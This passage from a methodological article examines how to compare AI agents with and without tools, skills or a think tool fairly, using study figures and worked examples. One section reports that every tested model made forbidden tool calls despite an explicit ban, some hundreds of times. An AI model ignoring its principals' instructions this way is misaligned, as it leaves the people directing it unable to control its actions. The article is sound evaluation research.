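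The 16.6 points probably overstate what skills would add to an arbitrary set of tasks. During review, Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, which removed many of the cases where skills do nothing. They also counted a timed-out run as a failure only if they had no completed run to replace it, which loosens the time limit. If agents with skills time out more often, as they might when they have more to read, this rule favors them.

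A third condition tested whether any skill would help. On three configurations, the agent first wrote its own skills and then solved the task with only those. Pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the baseline without skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same configurations. So having skill files to open doesn't explain the gain. But the self-written condition isn't matched on effort. The researchers reviewed the logs and found that writing the skills took work away from solving the task, and that agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written and sometimes followed wrong advice in them.

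*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends this design and controls more of the surroundings. It runs each task with no skill, with a skill a person picked for it, and with a whole library installed from which the agent must choose. The task prompt is the same in all three conditions and names no skill. The difference in performance between no skill and the hand-picked skill measures how much the skill's content helps, and the difference between the hand-picked skill and the library measures how much the agent loses by having to find the skill itself.

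The researchers also control memory. Many harnesses carry notes from one session to the next, and these notes can do the same job as a skill. If a later run can read notes from an earlier one, the runs are no longer independent and the baseline improves for reasons unrelated to skills. For the main results, the researchers therefore start every run in a new session with a new workspace and memory store, and carry nothing over from finished runs. They turn memory on in a separate set of runs to measure its effect.

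Each task lists the tools it allows, with their versions, and every harness must offer exactly those tools. Otherwise a harness with many built-in tools would seem to benefit less from skills only because it needed them less. Limits on steps, time and tokens are the same in all conditions. The researchers plan to report actual cost, steps and time beside each score, without trying to equalize them.

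The November 2026 version of *SkillBuffBench* describes the design but reports no results because the runs are still in progress. The 3,168 planned runs will test 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, in four harnesses. They cover only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology, so the first results will provide little evidence about skills in general. One of the harnesses comes from BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's employer.

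### A loss that became a gain when the prompts matched

The surgical study by Zhang, Han and colleagues is a useful example because it includes both a matched and an unmatched comparison on the same images. In localization, one of its seven tasks, the model has to name the instrument in an image and draw a box around it. An answer counts as correct if the name is right and the box overlaps the reference box closely enough. The agents had one tool that outlines regions of the image without naming them and another that searches a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines, videos and case records.

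The unmatched comparison compared the model's direct answers with the full agent's, using the two different system prompts described earlier. In the matched comparison, both modes had the same task instruction and the same two-sentence request to reason. The mode with tools also had an instruction, which the researchers call neutral, saying that tools were available. The table shows the change in localization score for the five models tested in both comparisons.

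| Model | Full agent minus direct answers | Tools on minus tools off, prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | −10.6 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.9 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.7 | +4.9 |
| Lingshu-32B | +4.9 | −2.4 |

For InternVL2.5-8B, a small open-weight model, a loss of 10.6 points became a gain of 8.1. The result for Lingshu-32B, a medical model, moved in the opposite direction. So an unmatched comparison can make tools look either worse or better than a matched one does.

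The absolute scores for InternVL2.5-8B make the story less tidy. They are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed and false answers.

| Task | Direct answers | Full agent | Matched, tools off | Matched, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 11.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Naming the instruments in view | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Recognizing the surgical action | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

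With tools off, the matched mode scored zero on all three tasks, so adding tools could only raise the scores or leave them unchanged.

For the lower two tasks, the way the researchers chose the images probably explains the zeros. They built the test set from the examples that a panel of open models found hardest when answering directly, so it is no surprise that InternVL2.5-8B starts from nothing. Localization is different, because the model scored 11.3 on those images when it answered directly. Something in the matched setup, apart from the tools, cost it every correct box. The adding and subtracting from the first section gives the full account:

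> 8.1 − 11.3 = (8.1 − 0.0) + (0.0 − 11.3)
>
> −3.2 = +8.1 − 11.3

Using the same prompt in both conditions can still handicap the baseline. Without tools, the model scores 11.3 points lower under the matched setup than when it answers directly. Adding the tools raises its score by 8.1 points, which leaves it 3.2 points below its direct answers.

The answer format is one possible explanation. InternVL models normally mark boxes with their own tags, and the study has a localization template that lets them do so. Its general template instead asks for coordinates as fractions of the image's width and height. If the matched runs used the general template, the model may have given coordinates on its usual scale, which would put every box in the wrong place. The scoring code also treats any answer it can't read as empty and scores it zero. The region tool returns boxes, so its benefit might have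 come partly from giving the model coordinates in a usable form. That part of the gain would be real in this setup but would disappear with a better answer format. The raw outputs would show whether this happened.

Turning tools on didn't lower localization scores once the prompts matched, so the original 10.6-point loss is poor evidence that tools harm localization. But InternVL2.5-8B's best localization score in the table came from direct answers, so the reversal doesn't show that tools make the model better at finding instruments than it can be without them.

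The localization set is also small, with only 120 images. The four scores equal about 14 correct boxes for direct answers, one for the full agent, none with tools off and ten with tools on. The researchers ran no significance tests on localization because the images come from so few videos. Lingshu-32B's loss in the matched comparison is about three boxes.

Gemma-3-27B gives cleaner evidence that the tools can help, because its matched baseline was above zero on the other two tasks. Turning tools on raised its score from 5.2 to 9.3 for naming instruments and from 22.9 to 29.5 for recognizing actions. But the study doesn't mark any of the matched differences as statistically significant, and 29.5 is just below the 30.0 that a program would score by always giving the most common action.

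### Should everyone use the same harness?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons between models need a common harness and environment across whole benchmarks, as well as between two modes. Each benchmark could still have its own tasks and tools, and developers could still design their products as they like. They cite two harnesses with tool-use instructions of about 200 and 2,000 words. The longer instructions include worked examples and a planning procedure.

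UniACE puts the proposal into practice by splitting each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment, running every model in one general-purpose harness, and keeping the benchmark's original test of success. Zhu, Li and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into this harness and compared the results with the published scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on database tasks. The researchers attribute most of this gain to structured tool calls, which produced fewer unreadable commands than the original text format. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on retail customer service. On an earlier retail benchmark, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the published scores but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% in the shared harness. Some of these shifts may have causes other than the harness, because the original scores came from earlier runs by other teams, and providers can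 change a model between runs.

Someone testing a single tool needs much less than this. They only have to run both modes in any one harness, though the result may not hold in another. In *SkillsBench*, skills added 18.2 points to Claude Opus 4.7's score in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11.1 points in OpenHands, an open-source harness. A shared standard would make such results easier to compare, but a developer who wants to know what the tool adds in their own harness would still have to run both modes there.

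### What to publish

Readers can check whether a comparison is matched if the evaluator publishes four things:

- the full prompts for both modes, as the model received them, or as close to that as the provider allows
- a line-by-line difference between the two modes, including settings
- the tool definitions, word for word
- the logs of every run, with tool calls, results, tokens used and the reason the run ended

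The line-by-line difference is the quickest to read and the hardest to argue with. For a matched version of the warehouse comparison, with plus signs marking lines that only the calculator mode contains, it might look like this:

```
  You answer questions from warehouse staff.
  Break each problem into steps. Check that the result is
  plausible, and put the final number on its own line.
+ A calculator tool is available.
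+ Tool definition: calculator. Evaluates an arithmetic
+ expression and returns the result.
  Limits: 10 steps, 5,000 tokens, 60 seconds.
```

A diff of the text given to the agent in each condition would mark an added line such as "Check that the result is plausible" with a plus sign, so a reader would quickly see the confound. Some evaluators can't publish all of that text. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe each skill only by its purpose because several belong to collaborators. Outsiders will be able to see how much those skills help, but not what text they gave the agent.

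Official guidance on reporting is still being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. The guide covers agents as well as models, and one of its three parts deals with analyzing and reporting results. The announcement presents the practices as voluntary and doesn't mention prompts, tool definitions, logs or differences between modes. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions, such as how to design the harness. For agent evaluations, it refers evaluators to the NIST guide and to an example protocol from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

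## What is a fair baseline for an agent without the tool?

The matched protocol builds its baseline by removing the tool and the text that depends on it. Evaluators also build baselines in three other ways, and the choice can change the size of a tool's measured gain and even its sign. For the warehouse agent, the four baselines would look like this:

| Baseline | What the agent gets | What the gain over this baseline measures |
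|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool and its text | The general instructions only | The tool together with its definition |
| Keep the text, disable the calls | The calculator's definition and instructions, but the harness never runs a call | The calculator's results, compared with whatever the agent puts in their place |
| Keep the tool, forbid its use | A working calculator and the line "Do not use the calculator" | Permission to use the tool |
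| Write the best prompt for working without the tool | New instructions, such as "Multiply digit by digit, then check by dividing" | The agent with the tool, compared with the best known alternative |

### Removing the tool and its text

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 models did without tools. The models averaged 85.3% on arithmetic problems, where the tool would have been a code executor, and 54.7% on factual questions, where it would have been web search. They averaged 28.8% on summarizing named documents, where the tool would have been a second model that supplied short summaries.

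The 28.8% shows how this baseline can mislead. The second model was the agents' only source for the documents, so without it they had to summarize papers and novels from memory. A third of the documents were papers published after every model's knowledge cutoff. A gain over this baseline would mostly measure access to the documents. The same problem affects *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which trains a model to write its own tools. In one of its tests, the model answers questions about images, but it can't see them without a visual tool, so in the baseline it answers from general knowledge.

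These baselines can show that an agent needs some access to the information. To find out whether a particular tool is a good way to provide that information, the evaluator has to give it to the baseline agent in a simpler way. Khoeurn and colleagues did this by replacing their database translator with a plain lookup.

A baseline without the tool is also more useful if the evaluator keeps the result for each question, because an average score would not show which questions the agent got right alone but wrong with the tool. Yang and colleagues ran every question three times without tools and counted the model as able to answer it if at least two attempts were correct. They then gave the agents tools that returned wrong results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but when it saw a wrong result for a problem it could solve alone, it adopted that result 60.2% of the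 time.

### Keeping the text and disabling the calls

In early studies of tool use, researchers often built the baseline by keeping the tool's prompt and switching off the tool. The prompt contained worked examples that taught the model to call the tool. With the tool off, the model made up the tool's results.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) compares this baseline with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. One method it tests, SelfAsk, splits a question into simpler ones and sends each to Google Search. When search is disabled, the model answers the simpler questions itself. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts.

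| Model | SelfAsk with search | Same prompt, calls disabled | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 13.8 | 6.7 | 23.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 22.1 | 25.1 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 29.0 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 9.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |

With search, Flan-PaLM-62B scores about 7 points higher than it does with the same SelfAsk prompt and calls disabled, but 10 points lower than it does with step-by-step reasoning. The SelfAsk prompt itself lowers the score by about 17 points and search recovers less than half of that loss, so a paper that reported only the baseline with calls disabled would make search look like a success.

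The other three models scored higher with made-up results than with real ones. The raw search results may have been too long or confusing for them to use. When GPT-3 summarized each result in a separate step before continuing, its score rose from 23.6 to 31.5. The modes also overlapped slightly, because the model made up the result in the tool mode whenever a search failed.

Current models usually stop after a tool call and wait for the harness to reply, so an evaluator who disables calls has to decide what the harness returns when the agent attempts one. An error message may make the agent retry until it runs out of steps. Blocking calls through the provider's settings prevents these retries, but the agent still has instructions for a tool it can't call. Those instructions can lower its score, just as a task prompt that names a missing tool can.

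### Five pitfalls and a test of them

Jacovi and colleagues identified five pitfalls in earlier comparisons. They use "strategy" to mean a method, such as SelfAsk, for getting a model to use a tool.

1. Changing the strategy and the tool together. If one strategy uses Google and another searches Wikipedia, the better score may come from the better search engine.
2. Forcing the baseline to follow the tool's workflow. The best way to solve a task without a tool may look quite different, so the paper recommends several baselines, both structured and free-form.
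3. Testing only one model.
4. Using only one prompt and one set of worked examples.
5. Ignoring cost. In the paper's own experiments, tools multiplied the tokens read by 5 to 10 and the tokens written by 2 to 5.

To avoid these pitfalls, the researchers ran 342 experiments, most with 250 or 500 answers each. They tested five tool strategies on four models and four datasets, two requiring factual knowledge and two requiring arithmetic. Every strategy used the same search engine or calculator. For each combination, they used three sets of worked examples, containing three, five and seven examples. The baselines were step-by-step reasoning and the prompts of two tool strategies with tool calls disabled.

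A baseline without tools had the best average score in 10 of the 16 model-dataset pairs. These included all eight pairs that used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, or DROP, which asks for numbers based on a paragraph. Models with tools had the best average score in three of the four pairs on each of MuSiQue and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The count of 10 includes Flan-UL2-20B on DROP, although the paper's appendix omits those scores because the model could not solve the task with the prompts.

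Some of the wins for tools are weak. On GSM8K, the calculator's margin for Flan-PaLM-62B is one extra correct answer in 1,500. Flan-UL2-20B averaged 26.3% with the calculator and 20.2% with step-by-step reasoning, but the whole gap comes from the three-example prompt, where reasoning scored only 7.2%. With five and seven examples, reasoning scored 27.2% and 26.2%, slightly above the calculator's 26.2% and 26.0%. This is an example of the fourth pitfall, since testing only the three-example prompt would have shown a gain of about 19 points from the calculator.

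The results provide little evidence about current agents. The models date from 2022 and 2023, learned to use the tools from a handful of examples, and often called them incorrectly. In a sample of 50 errors, about 80% of the calculator failures came from wrong inputs. The researchers also ran each combination only once. But the pitfalls come from how comparisons are designed, so better models don't remove them.

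Later studies still run into several of these pitfalls. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use* calls ordinary step-by-step reasoning its "no-tool ceiling". "Ceiling" is too strong, because the score comes from a single standard prompt and a better prompt might beat it. This is the second pitfall. The paper also uses one small model, with 4 billion parameters, for nearly all its baselines, which is the third. The surgical study's matched baseline, which scored zero on three tasks, also looks like a case of the second.

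*Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) avoids the first pitfall by putting two different toolboxes into the same agent frameworks. It also tests two models. Tools consistently helped the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini already did well on most tasks without tools, so tools helped it less and sometimes made its results worse. But the measured gains include the effect of the agent framework, because the mode without tools is plain prompting and the modes with tools use a full framework.

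### Keeping the tool and forbidding its use

Banning the tool keeps its definition and the provider's added text in both modes, which makes the prompts more alike than removing the tool would. It is also the only option for an outsider testing a hosted agent whose tools they can't uninstall. But the agent may disobey the ban, and even if it obeys, the ban may change how it works.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open-weight models 450 tasks of three linked steps each, such as a calculation that uses the previous step's result. The models had tools available throughout. One prompt gave no rule about using them, another said "do not use any tools," and a third combined that ban with an instruction to reason first about whether the task needed a tool.

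| Model | No rule (% correct) | Ban (% correct) | Ban and reasoning step (% correct) | Calls made under the ban alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.2 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 108 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5 | 67.4 | 73.5 | 384 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.9 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 385 |

Every model broke the ban, and Llama-3.1-8B made more than one forbidden call per task on average. Leaving out the runs with forbidden calls would not fix the baseline, because agents probably break the ban more often on tasks where they need the tool, so the remaining tasks would be easier. Blocking the calls in the harness is safer, although the evaluator then has to deal with the problems of disabled calls.

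The wording of the ban also changes the result. Llama-3.3-70B's tools appear to add 25.7 points when the baseline is the ban alone, but 2.1 points when the baseline is the ban with a reasoning step. The second comparison isn't matched either, because the mode with no rule lacks the reasoning step. Adding the step to both modes doesn't produce a usable comparison, because Llama-3.3-70B then made no valid calls in either mode. It often described the call it intended to make without making it.

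This failure isolates the effect of the prompt's wording. On a separate set of 2,250 tasks with a reasoning step, Llama-3.3-70B made no tool calls under any of five instructions. It scored 42.4% when the prompt required tool use, 47.9% when the prompt gave no rule, and 54.8% when the prompt banned tools. So an instruction about tools can change the score by 12.4 points even when the agent never uses a tool. The model may have done better under the ban because it stopped describing calls and tried to answer.

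If the baseline prompt bans the tool, adding a penalty for breaking the ban changes the wording further. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider could reconstruct an agent's hidden skills by comparing its logs with and without them. Their "skill-disabled" mode leaves the skill installed but adds text before the task that announces an experimental condition, bans opening any skill, and states the penalty: "Accessing one fails the experimental condition even if the task succeeds."

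The agent in this mode therefore has to solve the task and also stay away from the skills. A cautious agent might avoid listing the files in a folder in case one of them is a skill. The warning also reveals that the run is an experiment, which the agent in the other mode isn't told. These effects would probably lower the baseline and make the skill look more useful.

Other parts of the baseline prompt could raise the baseline. Geng and colleagues write that the modes differ only in the instruction not to use skills. But the baseline prompt they print also includes permission to inspect the supplied files and write code, and an instruction to save any requested output in the current folder. On a spreadsheet task, the save instruction could prevent some failures. These lines are unrelated to skills and belong in both modes.

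The researchers publish the full prompt because they recognize that its wording affects the validity of the comparison. Their reconstructed skills raised the success rate by an average of 6.88 points over the skill-disabled reference. If the reference runs used the published prompt, as the paper's definition of "skill-disabled" implies, the 6.88 points include any effect of the ban.

A ban made sense in Geng and colleagues' simulated attack, because a real attacker couldn't uninstall the skill. But they ran the agents themselves, so they could have uninstalled it to measure the reference scores. An evaluator can measure the effect of a ban by removing the skill and running the agent with and without the ban. Any difference must come from the ban's wording, since there is no skill to use.

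### One shared prompt or the best prompt for each mode

Some evaluators use the same prompt with and without the tool, while others write the best prompt they can for each case. A shared prompt gives a matched comparison that readers can check line by line. With separate prompts, readers can't easily check how hard a team worked on the baseline. A team that has built a new tool will spend more time on the prompt that uses it, and any improvement from that extra work will look like a gain from the tool.

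The argument for separate prompts is that a shared prompt often suits one mode better. Suppose the warehouse team tries three prompts, removing any mention of the calculator when there isn't one, and gets these invented scores:

| Prompt | Without calculator | With calculator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt from the earlier example | 67% | 70% | +3 |
| Best prompt found for working without a calculator | 72% | 71% | −1 |
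| Best prompt found for working with a calculator | 66% | 76% | +10 |

Each row is a matched comparison, yet the calculator's effect ranges from −1 to +10 points. With the best prompt for each mode, the gain is 4 points (76 − 72). This figure is fair to both modes, but it no longer isolates the calculator:

> 76 − 72 = (76 − 66) + (66 − 72)
>
> +4 = +10 − 6

The calculator adds 10 points under the prompt written for it, and using that prompt without a calculator costs 6.

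Guidance on measuring the most a model can do supports using separate prompts for the agent with and without the tool. In its checklist for such experiments, the AI Security Institute advises researchers to use an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, including step-by-step reasoning. In a tool comparison, this means putting as much work into the baseline as into the agent with the tool, because a weak baseline makes the model look more dependent on the tool than it is.

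*Agents are under-elicited*, a case study of agents that repeatedly try to improve a score, found that general changes to prompts and harnesses roughly doubled performance. If a team made changes like these in only one mode, they could easily outweigh the effect of the tool.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the NAAIMES document mentioned earlier, recommends always keeping scoring the same but says that whether prompts should be the same depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing the effect of a particular prompt should hold the other settings constant, while one testing what a model can do should look for a prompt that suits it. This advice is about comparing models, though the document notes that many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations.

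To keep the comparison fair when each mode has its own prompt, the team should allow the same number of attempts, or the same hours of work, for writing each one. It should choose the prompts on practice tasks and test them on new ones, because part of the score of the best of 20 prompts on any set of tasks will be due to luck. The network also recommends recording what changed in each version, why, and how it affected the results. Readers can then see whether the baseline got as much attention as the agent with the tool.

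A study can report both baselines by running one extra mode, so the two sides don't have to settle on one. For Flan-PaLM-62B, the results would show that search adds 7 points to the SelfAsk prompt's score but leaves the agent 10 points below step-by-step reasoning. Someone trying to improve SelfAsk needs to know about the 7-point gain, and someone deciding whether to use it needs the 10-point gap.

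## How much of a gain comes from the instructions written for the tool?

Instructions written for a tool may help an agent even without the tool, or they may help only when the agent has it. An evaluator can find out which with a two-by-two design, running the agent with the old and the new instructions, each with and without the tool.

### Main effects and the interaction

Suppose the warehouse team adds a calculator and new instructions to convert every quantity to bottles and work out the answer as a single expression. The four modes get these invented scores:

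| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 60% | 64% |
| New instructions | 60% | 74% |

The two changes together add 14 points. The main effect of the calculator is its average effect across the two sets of instructions. It adds 4 points under the old ones and 14 under the new, so its main effect is 9. The instructions add nothing without the calculator and 10 points with it, so their main effect is 5. The interaction is the amount by which the calculator's effect changes when the instructions change:

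> Interaction = [Y(new, tool) − Y(new, no tool)] − [Y(old, tool) − Y(old, no tool)]
>
> = (74 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 10 points

If the team adds the calculator first, it will credit the calculator with 4 points and the instructions with 10. If it adds the instructions first, it will credit them with nothing and the calculator with all 14. Averaging over the two orders gives the main effects, which are 9 points for the calculator and 5 for the instructions. Each split adds up to 14, but none is the correct one, because 10 of the points require both changes. The team would do better to publish all four scores. The 9-point main effect is particularly easy to misread, since the calculator doesn't add 9 points under either set of instructions.

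An interaction can also come from the upper limit of the scoring scale. An agent that already scores 95% has only 5 points left to gain, so two changes that would each add 4 points on their own can't add 8 together.

The same design works with more than two changes, though each added change doubles the number of modes. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) studied agents that write mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It tested all eight combinations of three aids: a specialized translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search. The researchers created seven of these modes by switching tool definitions on and off in the system prompt. For the mode with no tools, they reused a single direct call to the model, reasoning that an agent loop without tools is equivalent. That shortcut is risky because every estimate that uses this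 mode would include the other differences between a direct call and an agent.

### Anthropic's test of a tool for thinking

In March 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* reported a test that included three of the four modes. The tool takes one argument, a thought, which the harness only adds to a log. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post of the same title that it "does nothing at all". That makes it a no-op tool, although Anthropic offered it as a useful addition, not as a control. Any benefit must come from the text the model writes in the call or from the text that comes with the tool.

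Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks for an airline (50) and a retailer (115). The agent has a policy in its system prompt and tools for reading and changing a database, and another model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

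For the airline, Anthropic also wrote an optimized prompt with advice on what to think about and two worked examples. The table gives the average score for a single run and the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs. Extended thinking is a setting that has the model reason before it starts its reply.

| Airline mode | Single run | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.100 |
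| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.100 |
| Think tool and optimized prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 |

The text of the same post gives different figures, 0.370 for the baseline and 0.570 for the tool with the prompt, and describes the change as a 54% relative improvement, while the table's figures imply 76%. The post doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the table looks more reliable. Its top score matches the 58.4% that R&D World reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on airline tasks. The table's figures also fit five runs on each of 50 tasks, whereas 0.370 would mean 92.5 successes in 250 runs, so the figures in the text must be rounded or come from other runs.

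Using the table, the gain divides like this:

> 0.584 − 0.332 = (0.404 − 0.332) + (0.584 − 0.404)
>
> 0.252 = 0.072 + 0.180

The tool alone accounts for 0.072, or 29%, of the gain. With 250 runs per mode, that is 18 more successes than the baseline, and adding the prompt brought another 45. Anthropic writes that the improvements lasted when the agent had to succeed up to five times in a row. This is true of the tool with the prompt but not of the tool alone, which solved 5 of the 50 tasks every time, the same number as the baseline.

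The prompt also confounds the comparison with extended thinking. Anthropic reports that the tool with the prompt did significantly better than extended thinking, but extended thinking ran without the prompt. When neither had it, the tool scored 0.404 and extended thinking 0.412, a difference of only two runs. The test therefore gives no reason to think that the tool works better than extended thinking.

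According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. All four modes used the same tasks, so the faults don't necessarily favor one of them, but the size of each gain could change on a corrected set.

### The mode that Anthropic didn't run

Anthropic didn't test the optimized prompt without the tool, so the 0.180 could be an effect of the prompt alone, an interaction with the tool, or a mixture. Here are three scores the missing mode might have had:

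| Prompt without tool (hypothetical) | Gain from the prompt without the tool | Gain from the tool with the prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.332 | 0 | 0.252 | +0.180 |
| 0.512 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 0.584 | 0.252 | 0 | −0.072 |

If the agent scored 0.332 with the prompt but without the tool, the prompt would add nothing on its own, and a developer would need both to get the full gain. A score of 0.512 would mean that the gain from each doesn't depend on whether the other is present. At 0.584, the developer could drop the tool and keep the entire gain.

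Some of the gain would probably remain without the think tool, because the prompt instructs the model to list the rules that apply, check that it has the information it needs, and check its plan against the policy. The prompt's examples also work through airline rules in detail. One calculates the baggage fee for regular, silver and gold members on a booking for three passengers with two checked bags each, and lists how many certificates and cards a customer may use to pay. Yao and colleagues point out that the booking tool doesn't enforce the baggage allowance, so the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for. A worked example of that calculation could help an agent with no think tool.

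The missing prompt would be fairly easy to write. The original tells the model to "use the think tool as a scratchpad to" carry out its checks. Without that phrase, the instruction could read:

> Before you act or reply, list the rules that apply to the request, check that you have all the information you need, and check your plan against the policy.

The worked examples would stay the same apart from their labels, which name the tool. Sometimes the mode without the tool also needs an extra instruction of its own. When Khoeurn and colleagues removed their database translator, they asked the agent to infer the table and column names from the business terms, since it could no longer look them up. Such an instruction contributes to the measured effect of removing the tool, so the evaluator should publish it.

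A harder decision is where the agent should write its checks. The simulated customer in τ-bench reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so checks written in a message could change the conversation. To avoid this, the harness could let the agent write its checks between two markers and remove that text before the customer sees the message. Comparing this setup with the think tool would show whether a tool call is a better place for the checks than ordinary text. The evaluator would also have to run the prompt with nowhere to write checks, to find out whether reading the examples is enough.

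### The think tool on other tasks

On the retail tasks, Anthropic added the tool without the optimized prompt. The score rose from 0.783 to 0.812, while extended thinking scored 0.770. This is closer to a matched comparison than the airline test, which added the tool and the optimized prompt together, and the gain is much smaller. If Anthropic again ran each task five times, the gain is 17 more successes in 575 runs. Anthropic attributes the result to the simpler retail policy, saying that Claude could improve just by having space to think.

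Anthropic also tested a think tool on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs for agents to fix. It compared 30 samples with the tool and 144 without, and reported that the tool's "isolated effects" improved performance by 1.6% on average (p < .001). Anthropic used Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal sample sizes. However, the difference could partly reflect other changes if some of the 144 samples came from an earlier version of the harness or prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say in its post when it collected them.

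"Isolated" is also too strong because of the tool's description. The description includes advice to think of several ways to fix a bug after finding its cause and to judge which would be simplest and most effective, along with similar advice for failing tests. A developer could put that advice in the system prompt without adding a tool. The test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how much of it comes from the advice rather than the tool.

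Anthropic later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over a dedicated think tool in most cases, saying it offers similar benefits with better integration and performance. A copy saved in July 2025 doesn't contain the note. A team considering a think tool should therefore use extended thinking as its baseline and give both the same advice on what to check.

Newer results with other models and tasks are mixed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed a think scratchpad from one part of a system for solving abstract puzzles. The share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, and the cost fell by 32%. According to the paper, the loss could come from having less reasoning text or from losing a separate place to put it.

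In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy-game benchmark, each of 18 models played ten games against itself, with only one side given a private scratchpad. The side with the scratchpad won 61 games, lost 114 and drew 5, and came out ahead for only three models. Most of the models were playing at their highest tested level of thinking, which may have left the scratchpad little to add. The researchers had also chosen those levels in games without scratchpads, which may have favored the side without one.

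### Changing the instructions while the tool stays the same

Half of a two-by-two design can be useful on its own. In their study of wrong tool results, Yang and colleagues kept the tools the same and changed the instructions for handling what they returned. They tested six models with web search, a second model that summarized documents (a sub-agent), and a code executor. Each of three new prompts added one instruction to the original:

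- Compare: check the result against what the model already knows and the constraints of the task.
- Verify: if the result conflicts with either, make one further check of a different kind.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the original prompt. Adoption is the share of runs in which a wrong result that reached the agent ended up in its final answer, so a negative number in the last column is an improvement.

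| Tool | Added instruction | Change in accuracy, correct results | Change in adoption, wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 |
| Search | Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Search | Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Sub-agent | Compare | −4.5 | −9.8 |
| Sub-agent | Verify | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| Sub-agent | Disclose | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Code executor | Compare | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Code executor | Verify | +0.1 | −9.8 |
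| Code executor | Disclose | +0.1 | −1.6 |

The compare and verify instructions significantly reduced adoption with every tool. But the compare instruction also significantly lowered accuracy when search and the sub-agent were correct, probably because it made some models doubt good results. The compare instruction can therefore raise or lower the measured value of search, depending on how often search is wrong. A benchmark in which the tool always works would show only the loss of accuracy.

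These averages hide large differences between models. With the code executor, the verify instruction cut adoption by 29.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano but barely changed it for Gemma-4-31B (+0.2). With the sub-agent, the disclose instruction raised adoption by 11.5 points for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

An instruction can also change which runs count towards the result. The adoption rate covers only runs in which the agent received the wrong answer, and the compare instruction changed which questions those were. In search, GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% with this instruction. On the 316 questions where the model received the wrong answer under both prompts, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%, so most of the apparent 15.9-point improvement came from counting a different set of questions. The changes in the table avoid this problem by using only questions that count under both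 prompts.

Yang and colleagues ran these instructions only with the tools present, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. The compare instruction for the code executor mentions results the model can derive independently, which might lead an agent without a tool to check its own arithmetic.

The study's basic prompts with and without the tool also match more closely for search than for arithmetic. For search, the version with the tool only adds a sentence describing the tool. For arithmetic, the instruction changes from "Solve the problem yourself" to "Use the tool to solve the problem". This change may affect one of the study's most striking results. The six models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user's message supplied them. The researchers caution that these conditions also differ in tool access and conversation structure.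 The instruction differed as well if the runs with user-supplied numbers used the no-tool prompt, as the equivalent search runs did.

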